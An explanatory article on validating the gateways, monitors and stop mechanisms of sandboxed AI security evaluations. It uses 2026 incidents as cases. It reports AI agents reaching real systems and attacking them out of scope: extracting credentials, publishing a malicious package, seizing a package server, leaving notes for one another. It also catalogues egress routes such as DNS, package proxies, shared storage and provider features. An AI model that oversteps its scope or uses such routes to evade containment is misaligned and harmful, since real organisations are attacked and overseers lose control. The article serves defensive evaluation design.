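# Validating the safety and containment controls of a security evaluation: objectives, enforcement points, evidence and verdicts

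## What it means to validate a control, and why evaluations need it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In an agent evaluation, testers give the agent a task and record how far it gets. In a security evaluation the task is often an attack, because developers want to know before release whether a model could break into a computer network. One common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of secret text (the "flag") on a machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers commonly run the model without the filters that would block such work in the released product, because those filters would hide what the underlying model can do.

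An exercise like this deliberately puts a capable attacker to work, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the attack can do no harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, uses a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer) to keep the work away from the underlying hardware, and has a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Other systems around the sandbox handle logging, monitoring and shutdown. Guidance from the Australian government, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), calls the whole assembly an "AI testing harness".

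A control is any safeguard in the evaluation setup meant to prevent, detect or stop an unwanted event. A blocking control prevents an action. For example, a network gateway can deny traffic to all but listed destinations. A detecting control detects an action and raises an alert, as a monitor does when it reads the agent's transcript or network traffic. A stop mechanism ends the run. These controls depend on one another, since an alert does little good if nobody who receives it can shut the agent down.

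Validating a control means producing evidence that it works as intended in the environment where the evaluation will run. Evaluations need this both for safety and because their results depend on the controls. If an agent in a supposedly sealed machine could look up the answer online, its score no longer measures skill. Similarly, if the monitor wasn't running, a report of "no escape attempts" is no evidence that none occurred.

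### Four claims about a control

Someone who says that the network is blocked may mean that a block exists, that it is configured correctly, that it is operating during this run, or that it achieves its objective of keeping forbidden traffic from getting out. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A design document shows that a gateway exists, a settings file shows how it is configured, and a log from the run shows that it was operating. Only an attempt to send forbidden traffic tests the objective, and only for the routes tried.

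A control can easily be configured but not operating. GitLab, whose platform runs coding agents for software teams, describes how this can happen in a guide to its own sandbox. The sandbox applies only if the job's software image includes the sandbox program, the session runs on the right kind of machine, and the job has enough privileges to create isolated compartments in the operating system. If any of these conditions fails, the agent's job still runs, but without the sandbox or its network settings, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. A reviewer who read the settings file would find a sound allowlist (a list of the only permitted destinations) and approve it. GitLab has since added an option that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable. However, this option works by checking the job for the sandbox program, which teams using their own software images supply themselves,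 so GitLab does not guarantee complete isolation for those teams.

A control can also operate as configured and still miss its objective. GitLab notes that every service on an allowlist adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. In a July 2026 case of this kind, OpenAI's models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* attributes the escape to an unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy at the edge of the isolated environment.

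### Positive and negative controls

A test of whether a control achieves its objective may itself be broken. Laboratories have long dealt with this problem using a check that is also called a control. *Control*, an entry in a forensic-science lexicon on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a test that demonstrates that a method works correctly and that the data are valid. A positive control confirms that the procedure produces the expected result, and a negative control confirms that it does not produce an unintended one.

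When a toxicology laboratory tests a blood sample for a drug, the analyst also tests blood with a known quantity of the drug added (the positive control) and blood known to be free of it (the negative control). If the instrument misses the drug in the positive control, a negative result for the sample is uninformative, and if it reports the drug in the negative control, a positive result is uninformative. The analyst can use the sample's result only when both controls give the expected results.

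Like an instrument that found nothing, a silent monitor is ambiguous. The agent may never have tried to get out, or the monitor may have crashed. A probe, which is a harmless action taken deliberately to see how a control responds, distinguishes the two cases. If a tester attempts a forbidden connection and the monitor raises an alert, the positive control has worked. If the monitor then stays quiet during ordinary permitted traffic, the negative control has worked too. Below, "control" alone means a security control, and laboratory controls are always called "positive" or "negative".

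### The incidents at Anthropic and Irregular

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that it had been running attack exercises without the network block it thought was in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the first account. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own transcripts, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to attacks on real organisations, in three separate incidents, the earliest in April.

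All six runs involved evaluation environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks on behalf of their developers. Each run's prompt included a statement that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but internet access was open.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company whose name matched a real website. After failing against the simulated target, the model found the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

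Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional environment with instructions for employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package under that name and, after a long search for an email address that would let it register, published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

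The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its intended target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped later in the run after concluding that the host was unrelated to the exercise.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. The models had not broken anything to get out. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape", because a misunderstanding between the companies had left the environment connected.

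The July account was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs and was three months earlier than any incident previously identified. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

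A second safeguard also failed in the January incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it. According to Anthropic, the abort command did not work because of a misconfiguration in the company's evaluation harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then looked for other routes to the flag and, because it could still reach the internet, broke into a third party's machine.

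Anthropic also retracted part of its explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for parts of the simulation. By September it thought that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements, and it described the reasoning as biased towards continuing. In one of its experiments, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction that loses so much of its effect within three turns cannot replace a blocked network, and *Securing AI testing environments* also cautions against relying on prompts alone.

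What is known about the cause of the incidents comes from the two companies involved, as there are no independent findings yet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published a review of the incidents as of mid-November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation.

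### What each company says went wrong

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. It says the problem could have been caught by careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations began, real-time monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough reading of transcripts or network logs by either company. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

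Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (dated 14 August by The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, 2026) also says that internet access was on by mistake, but it focuses on the fictional company's name. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. Its remedies include a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up with the customer, better log monitoring, and revalidation before each run, because someone could register a matching domain at any time.

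Irregular also says the attacks were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, in logs already full of the hostile activity the exercise required. This is a fair point about monitors that try to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. It is much weaker for an environment that is supposed to have no internet access, where any successful connection to a public address is cause for alarm, whatever the agent was doing. Anthropic's second search began with signs of this kind, public network addresses and web addresses in the transcripts.

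The companies disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says the three incidents it disclosed in July each involved a different scenario, and that the January incident occurred in another challenge in the same environment. The difference matters because disabling a scenario removes a fault confined to it, while a fault in a shared environment means everything that runs there has to be checked. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and a booby-trapped package and a coincidence of company names are hard to explain as parts of one scenario. Irregular has also not given a total number of attacks, and The Blaze reports that security researchers criticised it for this.

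They largely agree that somebody should have checked before the run, but a simple check might not have been enough in every case. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the container had direct internet access, so a single request to a public website from inside it would have exposed the fault. Mythos 5 got out with credentials that it found during the task, so a request from its starting machine might well have failed and falsely reassured everyone. The word "all" in Anthropic's phrase about internet access paths is therefore important, because a test of direct access alone could miss a route like the one Mythos 5 used.

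### The running example

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no outside connection except to the model's API, the interface through which software sends text to the model and receives its output. The testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Some evaluations need the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents access before the incident discussed in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and in that case the question is what the agents do with the access. The case without internet access is simpler, which makes it a good example for the whole method.

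Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine whose only intended way out is a gateway that passes calls to the model's API and denies everything else. A monitor must raise an alert on any other attempt at egress (network traffic leaving the test environment), and an operator who receives the alert can end the run. A diagram showing the gateway supports the claim that the control exists. An allowlist with a single entry shows that the gateway is configured as intended, and a log containing this run's API calls shows that it is operating. The objective requires that the agent have no route around the gateway, and none of this evidence establishes that.

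To close that gap, the team first writes a control declaration for each control. It records the objective (a testable statement of what the control must prevent, detect or stop, and in what scope), the enforcement point (the component that actually allows, blocks or stops the action), the evidence producer (the component or person whose record shows what the control did) and the criteria for a verdict. The team then traces the real system to confirm that the enforcement point is where the declaration puts it, and decides whose records to trust. It tests the blocking control by sending probes against it. It tests the detecting control by planting known events and measuring the detection rate, which is the share of those events that the monitor reports. It also deliberately breaks a control under supervision, which is called a watched failure, to see whether the test reports the break. The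 verdict is pass, fail or, when the evidence doesn't establish whether the control met its objective, inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict needs a follow-up, and a pass lapses when the environment changes.

No single standard appears to set out this whole sequence. The practice of testing a safeguard by trying to get past it comes from security assessment, and the verdict of inconclusive comes from conformance testing, which checks a product against a written specification. The positive and negative controls come from the laboratory. The list of things to check comes from voluntary key practices for AI agents that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026. The practices call for operators to validate monitors, logging, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms before they restart agents after an incident, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident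 practices* reports. A team that follows the combined method cannot claim certification under any one standard on that basis.

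## Declaring what a control must do

Before a team can test whether "the sandbox is isolated", it has to decide what would count as a failure. Suppose the agent can look up an outside website's network address but cannot connect to the site. One engineer may call that isolation, while another may object that the lookup itself sends a message to an outside server and that an agent can hide stolen data in the name it looks up. The team settles such questions in a written control declaration before anyone sends a probe.

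### The fields of a declaration

The declaration has eight fields. Four describe the control and its test: the objective, the enforcement point, the evidence producer and the criteria for each verdict. The other four (scope, assumed adversary, owner and expiry) limit what a verdict covers.

The scope lists the machines, kinds of traffic and stages of the run that the objective covers, and what it leaves out. The exclusions deserve as much care as the rest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI agents in banks, and in its two worked examples the out-of-scope statement is longer than the claim.

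The assumed adversary is whoever the control has to withstand, described by what they can do. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, a method for auditing AI features built into operating systems, Chung and Badhe (2026) sort adversaries into seven access classes, from someone who plants text in a document to malware running on the device. They warn that a result for one class does not imply the same result for a stronger one. The same applies to sandboxes, where a gateway that stops an agent with an ordinary user account may not stop one that has made itself administrator of its machine.

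The owner is the named person responsible for the control. The expiry is the date or change after which any pass is no longer valid. *HDF Amendments*, part of a data format for security tests from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, combines the two in an example waiver, a record that lets a system depart from a requirement. The waiver lists who applied it, the reason, the supporting evidence and the expiry date.

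### From a vague objective to testable ones

"The sandbox is isolated" becomes testable once the team names an actor, an action, a boundary and a period. The actor should include every program the agent starts, since some may keep running after the agent has finished. "Send data" is a better action than "open a connection" because it also covers the address lookup that precedes a connection. The boundary should be a place where someone can measure, such as the virtual machine's network interfaces. The period should begin when the machine starts, because engineers may open the network to install software before the agent receives its task. The objective for the gateway is then that no program in the virtual machine can send data to any destination except the model's API, from the machine's start until its deletion.

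This is much narrower than "isolated". An isolated sandbox would also refuse incoming connections, prevent the agent from reaching the computer that runs the virtual machine, and share no files with other systems. Each of these depends on a different component and needs a different test, so each needs its own declaration.

Security assessors already split controls in this way. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A is a guide to checking the controls of an organisation's computer systems, and its fifth revision (NIST, 2022) restructured the procedures to work better with automated tools. Each procedure breaks a control into assessment objectives made up of determination statements, which are short claims that an assessor can check one at a time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026) shows how this works. It adapts a related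 NIST guide for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information, and takes its procedures from Canada's counterpart to 800-53A.

Its procedure for privileged accounts (those with administrator powers) starts with a blank where the organisation must name the people or roles that may hold one. The assessor then determines whether three statements are true: only those people or roles have privileged accounts, they use ordinary accounts for ordinary work, and they carry out administrative tasks from a dedicated workstation cut off from other networks. The procedure also lists what the assessor can examine, whom to interview and what to test, including an attempt to break into the workstation. The assessor makes a finding for each statement, so a failure can be traced to a particular part of the control. The assessor also checks that the blank has been filled, so an organisation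 that never decided who may be an administrator cannot pass by default.

The procedure for managing accounts, for example, is split into more than twenty statements, with separate ones for creating, enabling, modifying, disabling and removing an account. An organisation could easily create accounts well but neglect to remove them, and a single question about "account management" would not reveal this.

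The Canadian guidance also separates the existence of a control from its coverage. Its example is a fence around three-quarters of a site, which leaves the site open. Similarly, if a gateway filters only IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, and the virtual machine also has an address under the newer IPv6, the agent may be able to bypass the gateway.

### Two complete declarations

For the running example, the declaration for the gateway might read as follows.

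| Field | Gateway |
|---|---|
| Objective | From the start of the virtual machine until its deletion, no program in it can send data to any destination except the model's API. |
| Scope | All network interfaces of the machine, IPv4 and IPv6, and address lookups. Excludes the content of API calls and whatever the API's provider does with them. |
| Assumed adversary | An agent with administrator rights in the machine, able to install software and use any password or key it finds there. Excludes attacks through flaws that the makers of the gateway or the virtual-machine software do not know about. |
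| Enforcement point | The deny-by-default rule on the gateway, which runs on a separate computer. |
| Evidence producer | A traffic recorder on the outer side of the gateway, which the agent has no means of altering. |
| Pass | The recorder shows a successful test call to the API. The testers send every probe on the attached list, and the recorder shows none of them getting out. |
| Fail | The recorder shows traffic from the machine to any other destination. |
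| Inconclusive | Any other outcome, such as a failed API call or a probe that the testers could not send. |
| Owner | The infrastructure lead, by name. |
| Expiry | The end of this evaluation, or any earlier change to the machine, the gateway or the network. |

The monitor needs a declaration of its own.

| Field | Monitor |
|---|---|
| Objective | While the virtual machine is running, an alert reaches the operator on duty within 60 seconds of any attempt by a program in it to send data anywhere except the model's API, even if the gateway blocks the attempt. |
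| Scope | Attempts that leave the machine as network traffic. Excludes plans that the agent only writes about, and misuse of the permitted API connection. |
| Assumed adversary | The same agent, which may also space out its attempts or use unusual protocols. It cannot alter software outside its machine. |
| Enforcement point | The alert rule in the monitor, which reads traffic between the machine and the gateway. (A monitor blocks nothing, so this field holds the component that decides to raise the alert.) |
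| Evidence producer | The operator's alert log, compared with a separate recording of the traffic leaving the machine. |
| Pass | An alert arrives within 60 seconds of each of 20 planted attempts, and none arrives during ten minutes of API calls alone. |
| Fail | The recording shows that a planted attempt left the machine, and no alert arrived within 60 seconds. |
| Inconclusive | Any other outcome, such as a planted attempt that never left the machine, or an alert during the API calls. |
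| Owner | The head of monitoring, by name. |
| Expiry | As for the gateway, and also any change to the alert rules or to the way alerts reach the operator. |

Both tables include "any other outcome" so that every possible result has a verdict. The permitted API call is a positive control for the traffic recorder, and the ten quiet minutes are a negative control for the monitor.

The 60 seconds, the 20 attempts and the ten minutes are values for the team to choose, like the blanks in the Canadian procedures. A team that cannot justify its time limit should base it on how quickly an agent could do damage and how long the operator needs to end the run.

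The gateway's adversary field excludes unknown flaws, so a pass would give no assurance against a repeat of the Hugging Face breach. An owner who signs the declaration accepts that risk and has to look for another layer to cover it.

The scope must also cover the permitted connection. Anthropic's August practices for outside testers call for keeping API keys outside the environment. In this design, the gateway can add the key to each call, so the agent has one fewer credential to find.

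### Why the criteria come first

Suppose the gateway refuses every connection, but the recorder shows that one address lookup reached an outside server. Under the declaration above, the gateway fails. A team with no written criteria and an evaluation due to start that afternoon could easily conclude, in good faith, that the objective didn't cover lookups. A vague objective allows both readings, and the result makes this one more convenient.

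Several methods set the criteria before anyone looks at the evidence. Hsu and colleagues want institutions to set "floors" before the test runs. These are the minimum results an institution needs before it may issue a profile. Chung and Badhe have the auditor record which claims are material before looking at evidence of outcomes. In MITRE's data format, the requirements file contains no findings because the assessment has not yet taken place.

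Criteria fixed in advance can still be wrong. Testers may discover halfway through that a planned probe makes no sense for this machine, or that the list omits an obvious route. OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for assessment documents, allows for this by recording the plan and the results separately. The plan lists the controls and objectives to assess, and the results list those the assessor covered, including any changes from the plan. A team can do the same with a declaration by issuing a new version, giving the reason for the change and testing again. The earlier result stays on file with the criteria used to judge it, so readers can see both versions.

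### Gemara and the Agent Reliability Profile

Two recent formats have many of the same fields. One is *Gemara* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It divides compliance work into layers so that different tools can exchange records. In Gemara, a control consists of an objective, which is a general statement of intent, and a set of assessment requirements, each of which is "a tightly scoped, verifiable condition" that an evaluator must confirm.

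OpenSSF's glossary entry *Assessment Requirement* equates that term with NIST's "assessment objective", so an "objective" in Gemara is one level higher than in NIST, which can confuse readers who use both. An objective in a control declaration has to be testable and is therefore closer to NIST's use.

OpenSSF's *ControlCatalog* is the template for writing controls. Every assessment requirement in it must list the situations in which it applies, which corresponds to scope. A control can also link to the threats it addresses, which loosely corresponds to the assumed adversary. The template has no field for the component that enforces the control, whoever produces the evidence, or an expiry date. Test results go into a separate record, OpenSSF's *EvaluationLog*, where each entry links to the requirement tested and gives the steps taken, the start time and the result. It can also include the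 evidence and the evaluator's confidence. OpenSSF's *Intent & Behavior Evaluation* recommends regularly simulating good behaviour as well as bad, which is why the gateway's declaration includes a permitted API call.

The Agent Reliability Profile, by Hsu and colleagues, starts from the deployed agent. For each control, it records whether the control is present, how it is configured, where the assertion comes from, how it was validated and the result. Every important field carries a label for its source: a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document, a named owner's statement, or none. If a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows writing, the profile shows the conflict. The claim about the controls fails if any of them exists in the documents but not in the running system. Each profile also has an owner and a list of changes that void it, and those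 in the worked examples are valid for at most one month.

For a security evaluation, Gemara is more useful for writing the objective and its conditions, and the profile is more useful for recording how well anyone knows that the control exists. The profile describes the controls an institution has chosen and tests whether they are real, but it leaves the institution and its regulators to decide whether they are enough. It is also a working draft, written for banks, and it proposes trying the profile on real deployments as the next step.

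### Common errors

The most common error is probably to write several objectives as one. "The monitor catches and stops escape attempts" combines three events: the monitor detects the attempt, the alert reaches the operator, and the run ends. If the run continues, the team doesn't know which of these failed. A blocked attempt can also mislead the team, since the gateway may have blocked it without the monitor detecting it. A worked example from OpenSSF starts with the objective of protecting software packages from interception on their way to a server. It divides this into three requirements that an evaluator can pass or fail separately: an encrypted connection to a server whose identity the system checks, a trusted path across untrusted networks, and a check of each package before use.

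A second error occurs when two organisations agree on a phrase but understand it differently, as Anthropic and Irregular did about internet access. "No internet access" could mean that the supplier blocks the network, that the customer should block it, or that the prompt forbids its use. A shared declaration reveals the difference because both sides have to agree on one enforcement point and one owner. If each company thought the other was responsible for the control, they find out before the run.

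Teams also go wrong when they treat a statement to the model as a safeguard. For example, a declaration for the line about internet access in Irregular's prompts would have to name the model as the enforcement point, even though the model is also the assumed adversary.

Such a statement can make matters worse when the real block is missing. Anthropic suggested in August that telling Claude it had no internet access, when it did, may have led the model to question whether the systems it saw were real. The company now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Every prompt should state which targets, actions and network connections are in scope and which are out.

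The advice makes sense even if what the models believed remains unsettled. If the network block fails, a claim that the environment has no internet access becomes false, and a model that notices the contradiction has to decide which part of its situation to doubt. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply. Anthropic's August post reports no test comparing the two phrasings. The instruction is worth including, but the gateway's declaration should not rely on it.

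The August practices also require the tester to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. It is sensible to take the wording for the prompt, the monitor and the gateway's allowlist from the same scope field, so that they cannot become inconsistent. The agent needs only that field, and telling it where the recorder is would help the adversary.

### The paperwork objection

Engineers may reasonably suspect that all this produces forms instead of safety. OpenSSF concedes in its own white paper that compliance often becomes the goal itself, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the announcement of a draft of 800-53A, states that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits", but saying so does not prevent them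 from becoming that.

A declaration copied from the configuration will always match the system, including its mistakes. The team must derive the objective from the harm it wants to prevent before comparing it with the settings.

Giving an untested declaration very little weight also helps. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a profile based on documents alone can support only a claim about what the institution believes it has deployed. Chung and Badhe rate a control that nobody can inspect no higher than "nominal", the lowest of their three positive levels. Under rules like these, a well-written declaration doesn't bring a team closer to a pass until someone tests the control with probes.

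No study yet shows that teams that write declarations have fewer incidents, so it is still unclear whether declarations are worth the effort. In the plan for trying out the reliability profiles, in-house testing counts as a success if institutions make findings that surprise them, such as controls that exist on paper but that nobody configured. The plan also includes checking whether those findings justify the cost of testing. A security team can judge its own declarations the same way. If ten of them have turned up no wrong assumption, missing owner or unexpected route, the team should shorten the form or examine the probes more closely. The declarations for the gateway and the monitor take about a page each, and most of the text can be reused for the next run.

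## Finding the enforcement point

The gateway's declaration lists a deny-by-default rule as the enforcement point. This is correct only if everything the agent can send must pass through the gateway, because a rule cannot block traffic that never reaches it. Before testing the gateway, the team has to trace every route from the agent to the outside world and find the component on each route that can block the action.

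### Tracing the paths

Drawing the system as a graph helps. Each program, machine, service and file store is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can send data to the second or make it act. A path is a chain of arrows from the agent to the protected thing. In the running example, a forbidden path ends at any outside destination other than the model's API. The objective holds only if every forbidden path contains at least one component that blocks it. The enforcement points of a blocking control must therefore form a cut, the graph theory term for a set of points that interrupts every such path.

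The team should trace routes between the agent and the internet from both ends. Starting from the agent, it lists the virtual machine's network interfaces, DNS server and shared folders, and every service the agent can log in to. Starting from the internet, it lists every component with an outside connection and checks which of them accept input from the virtual machine, or from anything the virtual machine can reach. Tracing from the internet finds routes that tracing from the agent tends to miss, because engineers often draw a service as the end of a path even when it accepts a request and then makes its own request elsewhere. OpenAI, in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, calls such routes "transitive paths".

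Passwords and keys also add arrows, as did the credentials Mythos 5 found during its task. The safest assumption is that the agent holds every credential it can reach. For each arrow, the team records which component could block it, under what rule, and who can change that rule. A path is open if nobody can name such a component anywhere along it.

### What an enforcement point must do

The classic requirements come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study focuses mainly on the "malicious user", a person with legitimate access who can write and run programs. A barrier around the system does not stop this user, who is already inside. An agent in a security evaluation is in much the same position, since the testers give it a machine and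 a command line.

Anderson's solution is the reference monitor, the idea that the system checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The hardware and software that carry out the check have to meet three requirements:

- They must be tamper-proof (Anderson also writes "tamper resistant"), because an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off.
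- The system must always invoke them. If some programs are exempt from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small.
- They must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

Anderson applies the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read from a disk or write to a printer. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had broken into it several times, which showed it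 was not tamper-proof.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the second requirement as a design principle called complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The team should therefore ask what happens if the virtual machine starts before the gateway has loaded its rules, or while the gateway restarts after a crash. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check. Many gateways examine only the first packet of a connection and let the rest through, so a connection may survive after an engineer removes its destination from the allowlist.

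Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why the rule should deny by default. A mistake in a list of permitted destinations usually blocks something useful, so someone complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden destinations lets traffic through and may go unnoticed.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to designing networks that don't grant access merely because a request comes from inside the network, separates deciding from enforcing. A policy decision point determines whether to allow a connection, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes it. In the running example, the allowlist and the software that interprets it make the decision, and the part of the gateway that forwards or drops packets enforces it. Both need protection, because an agent that can edit the allowlist doesn't need to defeat the gateway. In NIST's model, instructions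 reach the enforcement point over a separate channel from ordinary traffic, and the agent should have no access to that channel.

NIST also points out that an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its place in the flow of traffic. It compares this to an airport, where passengers mix freely after the security checkpoint. If the gateway passes a request to another service, it cannot control what that service does next.

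### Five paths in the running example

Suppose the team traces the running example and finds two components that the diagram left out. The virtual machine installs software through a package proxy, a server that fetches programs from public registries for it. The virtual machine also saves its results in a folder that other machines can read. The team now has to consider at least five paths that the agent could use.

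| Path | What can refuse | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct traffic | The gateway's rule | Confirm that the rule covers IPv4 and IPv6, that the machine has no other network interface, and that traffic stops if the gateway crashes. |
| Name lookup | The lookup server, which may sit outside the gateway's control | Replace an ordinary server, which forwards unknown names to the outside, with one that answers only for the API's name. |
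| Package proxy | A rule on the proxy's outer side | Install the packages before the run and remove the proxy, or give it a fixed stock of packages and no route to the internet. |
| Model API | The gateway, if it inspects each call, and after that only the provider | Reject calls that switch on features such as web search, which some providers run on their own servers. |
| Shared storage | The server that holds the files | Give each run its own storage, and keep machines with internet access from opening or running the files automatically. |

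The gateway is a sufficient enforcement point only for direct traffic. The package proxy is the clearest example of this limit. A gateway in front of the proxy handles a permitted request for a package, but the proxy's own connection to the internet lies beyond the gateway. An agent that takes over the proxy can use that connection. A fixed stock of packages is safer than a better filter because the proxy can then run with no route out, and an agent that takes it over gains no internet access.

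Shared storage is a less obvious path. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise mechanisms that several users share, because each could carry information between them. Two agents in separate virtual machines are not isolated if both can write to one folder. If one has internet access, the other can reach the internet indirectly.

The trace may also show that the declaration needs changing. The gateway's declaration excludes the content of API calls and whatever the provider does with them. If the provider's servers can search the web on request, the agent could send data to an outside site without violating the objective as written. The team should bring such provider features into scope and issue a new version of the declaration. The team should also either remove the package proxy or declare it, because the current objective permits no destination except the API.

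### Prompts, refusals and configuration files

An enforcement point must be able to block an action regardless of what the agent decides. A prompt is not an enforcement point, because it leaves the decision to the agent.

Prompts may still reduce risk considerably. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task) and surrounding software of a released product. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the experiments do not show how much of the reduction came from the prompt.

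Even if the prompt reduced attacks on outside systems a hundredfold, some would still occur when testers run an evaluation many times. If agents attacked in 10% of runs without the prompt, they would attack in 0.1% with it, or ten of every 10,000 runs. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

A model's refusal has the same weakness, and it fails all three of Anderson's requirements. The agent's context can change the model's decision, as Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 transcript showed. A script the agent has already started runs without calling the model again. And nobody can completely analyse a large language model.

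A configuration file does contain the policy, but it blocks no actions until another component loads and applies it, as GitLab's sandbox illustrates. The declaration should name that component, and the team should prevent the agent from accessing the file.

Some AI systems qualify as enforcement points. Anthropic has deployed a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to watch for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the tool from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes it an enforcement point for tool calls, but not for traffic from a program that an earlier call started. It can also misjudge an action, and nobody can verify it completely. OpenAI found that a similar reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts it tested. Such a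 model is a useful extra layer of protection, but a poor replacement for blocking the network.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach shows what can happen when a permitted service is the real boundary. OpenAI's agents worked in containers (isolated compartments on a shared computer), and those in the cyber evaluation had no direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, and the containers fetched packages from it instead of from public registries.

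The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server. OpenAI had given many workloads a shared login for fetching packages, so the agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw to do this. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the activity around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the server as a message board and a way through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server failed under load, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents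 began using another, previously unknown flaw in the package service to get out.

On 9 July an agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. A test of whether direct traffic was blocked would probably have passed that day, although other agents already had internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and ran code on 41 of its servers. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July.

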